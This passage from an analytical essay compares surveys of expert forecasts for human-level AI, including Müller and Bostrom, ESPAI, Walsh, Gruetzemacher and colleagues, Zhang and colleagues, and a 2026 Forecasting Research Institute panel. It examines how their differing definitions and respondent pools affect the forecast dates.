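Several other surveys of human-level AI don't use the word "unaided". Their definitions also differ from HLMI in how much human work the machines must cover, how well they must do it and what they may cost. If researchers weigh these details when they answer, they should give later dates for harder milestones.

### Most professions

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, a machine only has to carry out most professions as well as a typical human. They invited about 550 people, 170 replied, and the median date for an even chance of such a machine was 2040. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the field that tries to build machines with broad abilities, strongly influenced this result because they sent 72 of the replies, and their median was also 2040. The median was 2048 for participants in a conference on the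 philosophy of AI, and 2050 for both Greek AI researchers and the most-cited authors in AI.

Müller and Bostrom published respondents' comments, so there is some evidence of how people read this definition, which is lacking for ESPAI's. In *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, on the website of Müller's PT-AI conference, an anonymous respondent asked whether a system built for a single profession would qualify. If so, the respondent thought, machines might already have reached the target, depending on how one divides up the professions. "Scientist" could be one profession or hundreds. Another respondent, Rolf Pfeifer, objected that new professions appear all the time, so the list will have changed completely before HLMI arrives.

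ESPAI's "every task" disposes of the counting problem, because once machines can do everything, it no longer matters how anyone divides the work.

Tom Dietterich's comment comes closest to addressing human help. Dietterich saw little incentive to build HLMI with broad powers to act, and imagined systems that inform human decisions but have very limited permission to act on their own. Dietterich seems to have assumed that HLMI must act autonomously, although the definition doesn't mention autonomy. So respondents may still consider human help when a definition leaves out "unaided". The doubt about incentives also concerns adoption, which ESPAI tells respondents to set aside.

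Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, surveyed three new groups in January and February 2017 using Müller and Bostrom's definition. The median date for a 50% chance of machines meeting it was 2061 among 200 authors from general AI conferences, 2065 among 101 robotics experts, and 2039 among 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. Walsh had suspected that AGI researchers made the earlier survey's date too optimistic, and the experts' later dates are consistent with this.

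The dates 2061 and 2065 are less precise than they look. Respondents chose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and Walsh interpolated between the options. In both cases, the middle respondent chose 2075.

Because both definitions are called HLMI, people confuse them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the gap between HLMI and FAOL in ESPAI but defines HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's words. Using their definition makes the gap look much less strange than it is, since machines could easily manage most professions at a typical standard long before they could do every occupation better than people.

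### Shares of paid tasks

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, replaced "most" with percentages. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. Respondents forecast when it would be feasible for AI systems to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are currently paid to do, at or above the level of a typical human. The median forecasts for an even chance of reaching these three levels were 10, 25 and 50 years, or 2028, 2043 and 2068.

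The word "currently" fixes the list of tasks, which answers Pfeifer's objection. The survey also asked separately about specialized systems that "collectively" cover the tasks and a single system with broad abilities. For 90% of tasks, the median forecast was 25 years for specialized systems and 32.5 years for a broad one. For 99% of tasks, it was 50 years for both.

Percentages add a difficulty, because respondents had no list of tasks to calculate them from. If every distinct task counts equally, restoring a rare type of clock matters as much as driving a truck. Here too, it is unclear whether the machine may have human help. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of AI that cannot replace a lawyer but can do half of the lawyer's tasks. The lawyer would still be working, and might assign the machine its half and check the results.

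*Forecasting AI Progress*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey that asked when machines would "collectively" be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do each task in 2019. The relevant tasks were those listed in O*NET, a database of US occupations. The aggregate forecast of 289 researchers who had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) or ICML gave a 50% chance of this by 2060.

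This wording settles several questions that the ESPAI definition leaves open. Specialized machines count together, the human in the comparison is a median worker, and that worker has only the tools available in 2019, not later AI. Respondents are also to ignore tasks that law or culture reserves for people.

The definition has no cost requirement and doesn't include an instruction to think about feasibility rather than adoption. It also omits "unaided", so a respondent could credit machines with work that a person helps them finish, although "machines are collectively able" suggests that the machines do it themselves.

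### A panel in 2026

AI Impacts has kept the ESPAI questions almost identical in every round, so the series is better for tracking opinion than for comparing definitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a newer forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a different definition. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The paper covers the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

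The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, and running the system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

Respondents therefore don't have to wonder whether robots matter, how good the human worker is or exactly how much the machine may cost. But the cost limit covers only inference, the computing needed to run the system. The wages of people who guide the system or check its work apparently don't count, and the definition leaves unclear whether a system that needs such help can pass.

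Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be well after a system first meets the criteria. Because the system must be commercially available, the forecast also depends on adoption, at least by the company that sells it. A laboratory could have a suitable system for years without releasing it.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this agreement will come before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These are not dates by which the panel thinks AGI is as likely as not. For a person with the median expert's views,

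$$P(\text{agreement by 2050}) = 0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$$

The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, which makes the overall chance 60% by then. The overall chance would reach 50% earlier, perhaps around 2057. This conversion is rough, because the medians of separate answers may not match any one person's forecast.

### Do harder milestones get later dates?

The table puts the surveys in order of when they took place.

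| Survey | What machines must do | Who answered | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 170 people in four groups | 2040 |
| ESPAI, 2016 | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Machine-learning researchers | 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | AI experts; robotics experts; non-experts | 2061; 2065; 2039 |
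| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 50%; 90%; 99% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 164 conference attendees | 2028; 2043; 2068 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | More than 90% of paid tasks, better than the median worker | 289 machine-learning researchers | 2060 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | Experts; superforecasters | 2050; 2047 (if before 2100) |

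These definitions can't all be ranked by difficulty. The 2026 definition requires better performance than Walsh's but leaves out physical work. Other pairs are easier to rank. A machine that can do every task better than human workers can presumably do most professions as well as a typical human, so ESPAI's milestone should not come before Walsh's. Yet Walsh's AI experts gave the same date for Walsh's milestone as the ESPAI researchers gave for ESPAI's, and the robotics experts gave a later one.

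In the main text of the 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues call Walsh's question "almost identical" to theirs. They compare Walsh's dates of 2061 and 2065 with a median of 2057 for their own respondents, and conclude that the forecast holds up outside machine learning. In the supplement, however, they describe the older definition, on which Walsh's is based, as less demanding and say that such definitions should get earlier dates, other things being equal.

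The supplement is right about the wording, which weakens the conclusion in the main text. If Walsh's experts answered according to the lower threshold, they were more skeptical than the ESPAI researchers, because they expected most professions to take about as long as the ESPAI researchers expected every task to take. The similar dates show agreement about AI only if people in both surveys had much the same question in mind, such as "when will AI be as capable as we are?" That is quite plausible, but it would mean that the exact definitions had little influence on the answers.

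The surveys also differ in more than wording. The choice of respondents alone can move the date by decades. Walsh's AI experts and non-experts gave dates 22 years apart on identical wording, and the experts' date was 21 years later than that of Müller and Bostrom's respondents. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the American public's aggregate forecast reached 50% as early as 2026. Researchers' opinions may also have changed between surveys, and some surveys report the median answer while others average fitted curves.

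Differences in answer format do not explain the odd order. Müller and Bostrom, Walsh, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues all used only the fixed-probabilities framing, which tends to produce earlier dates. With that framing, the median ESPAI respondent in 2016 predicted a wait of 40 years, compared with 44 for Walsh's AI experts, so the order is slightly odder when the formats match.

Before forecasting HLMI, respondents to Walsh's survey judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation in the next two decades, with links to descriptions of the work and skills involved. Walsh's definition of HLMI is also about professions rather than tasks. Thinking about concrete jobs, which may explain ESPAI's late dates for FAOL, could also have led Walsh's respondents to give later dates, hiding the effect of the lower bar.

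When the same people consider several levels of difficulty, they give later dates for the harder ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked respondents about 50%, 90% and 99% of tasks on successive pages, and the median date got later each time. The true differences may be larger, because the analysis left out people whose answers implied "never", five for 50% of tasks and 15 for 99%. An earlier survey by Baum and colleagues, which Müller and Bostrom summarize, found the same pattern among 21 participants in an AGI conference. They expected machines to pass an exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, pass the Turing test (passing for human in conversation) by 2040 and do Nobel-level research by 2045.

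These results show that researchers can distinguish easier milestones from harder ones, but the layout prompts them to do so. Someone who has just written 25 years for 90% of tasks is unlikely to write 20 for 99%, whereas someone who sees only one definition has no other answer to compare theirs with.

The 2019 survey comes closest to comparing the definitions across separate groups. Zhang and colleagues gave 289 researchers the new definition. They also recontacted people from ESPAI 2016 and gave them the original HLMI question, including "unaided". The 49 whose answers they could match had an aggregate date of 2076, 16 years later than the other group's. The difference is in the direction that a stricter definition should produce.

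Part of this difference probably comes from who replied. In 2016 the same 49 people had an aggregate date of 2062, already slightly later than the full sample's 2058 by the same method. Only 14% of those who replied to the new invitation had studied in Asia as undergraduates, compared with 29% of those who did not reply, and researchers who studied in Asia tend to give earlier dates. The group is also so small that its shift from 2062 to 2076 was not statistically significant.

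By contrast, the larger group gave a later date, 2060 rather than 2058, although its question set a lower bar and forecasts for 13 of 18 narrower milestones had moved earlier since 2016. AI Impacts warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own because Zhang and colleagues reworded so many questions. Even if the 16-year difference is real, "unaided" is only one possible cause, since the original question also covers every task instead of 90%, includes a cost requirement and asks respondents to assume that science continues undisturbed.
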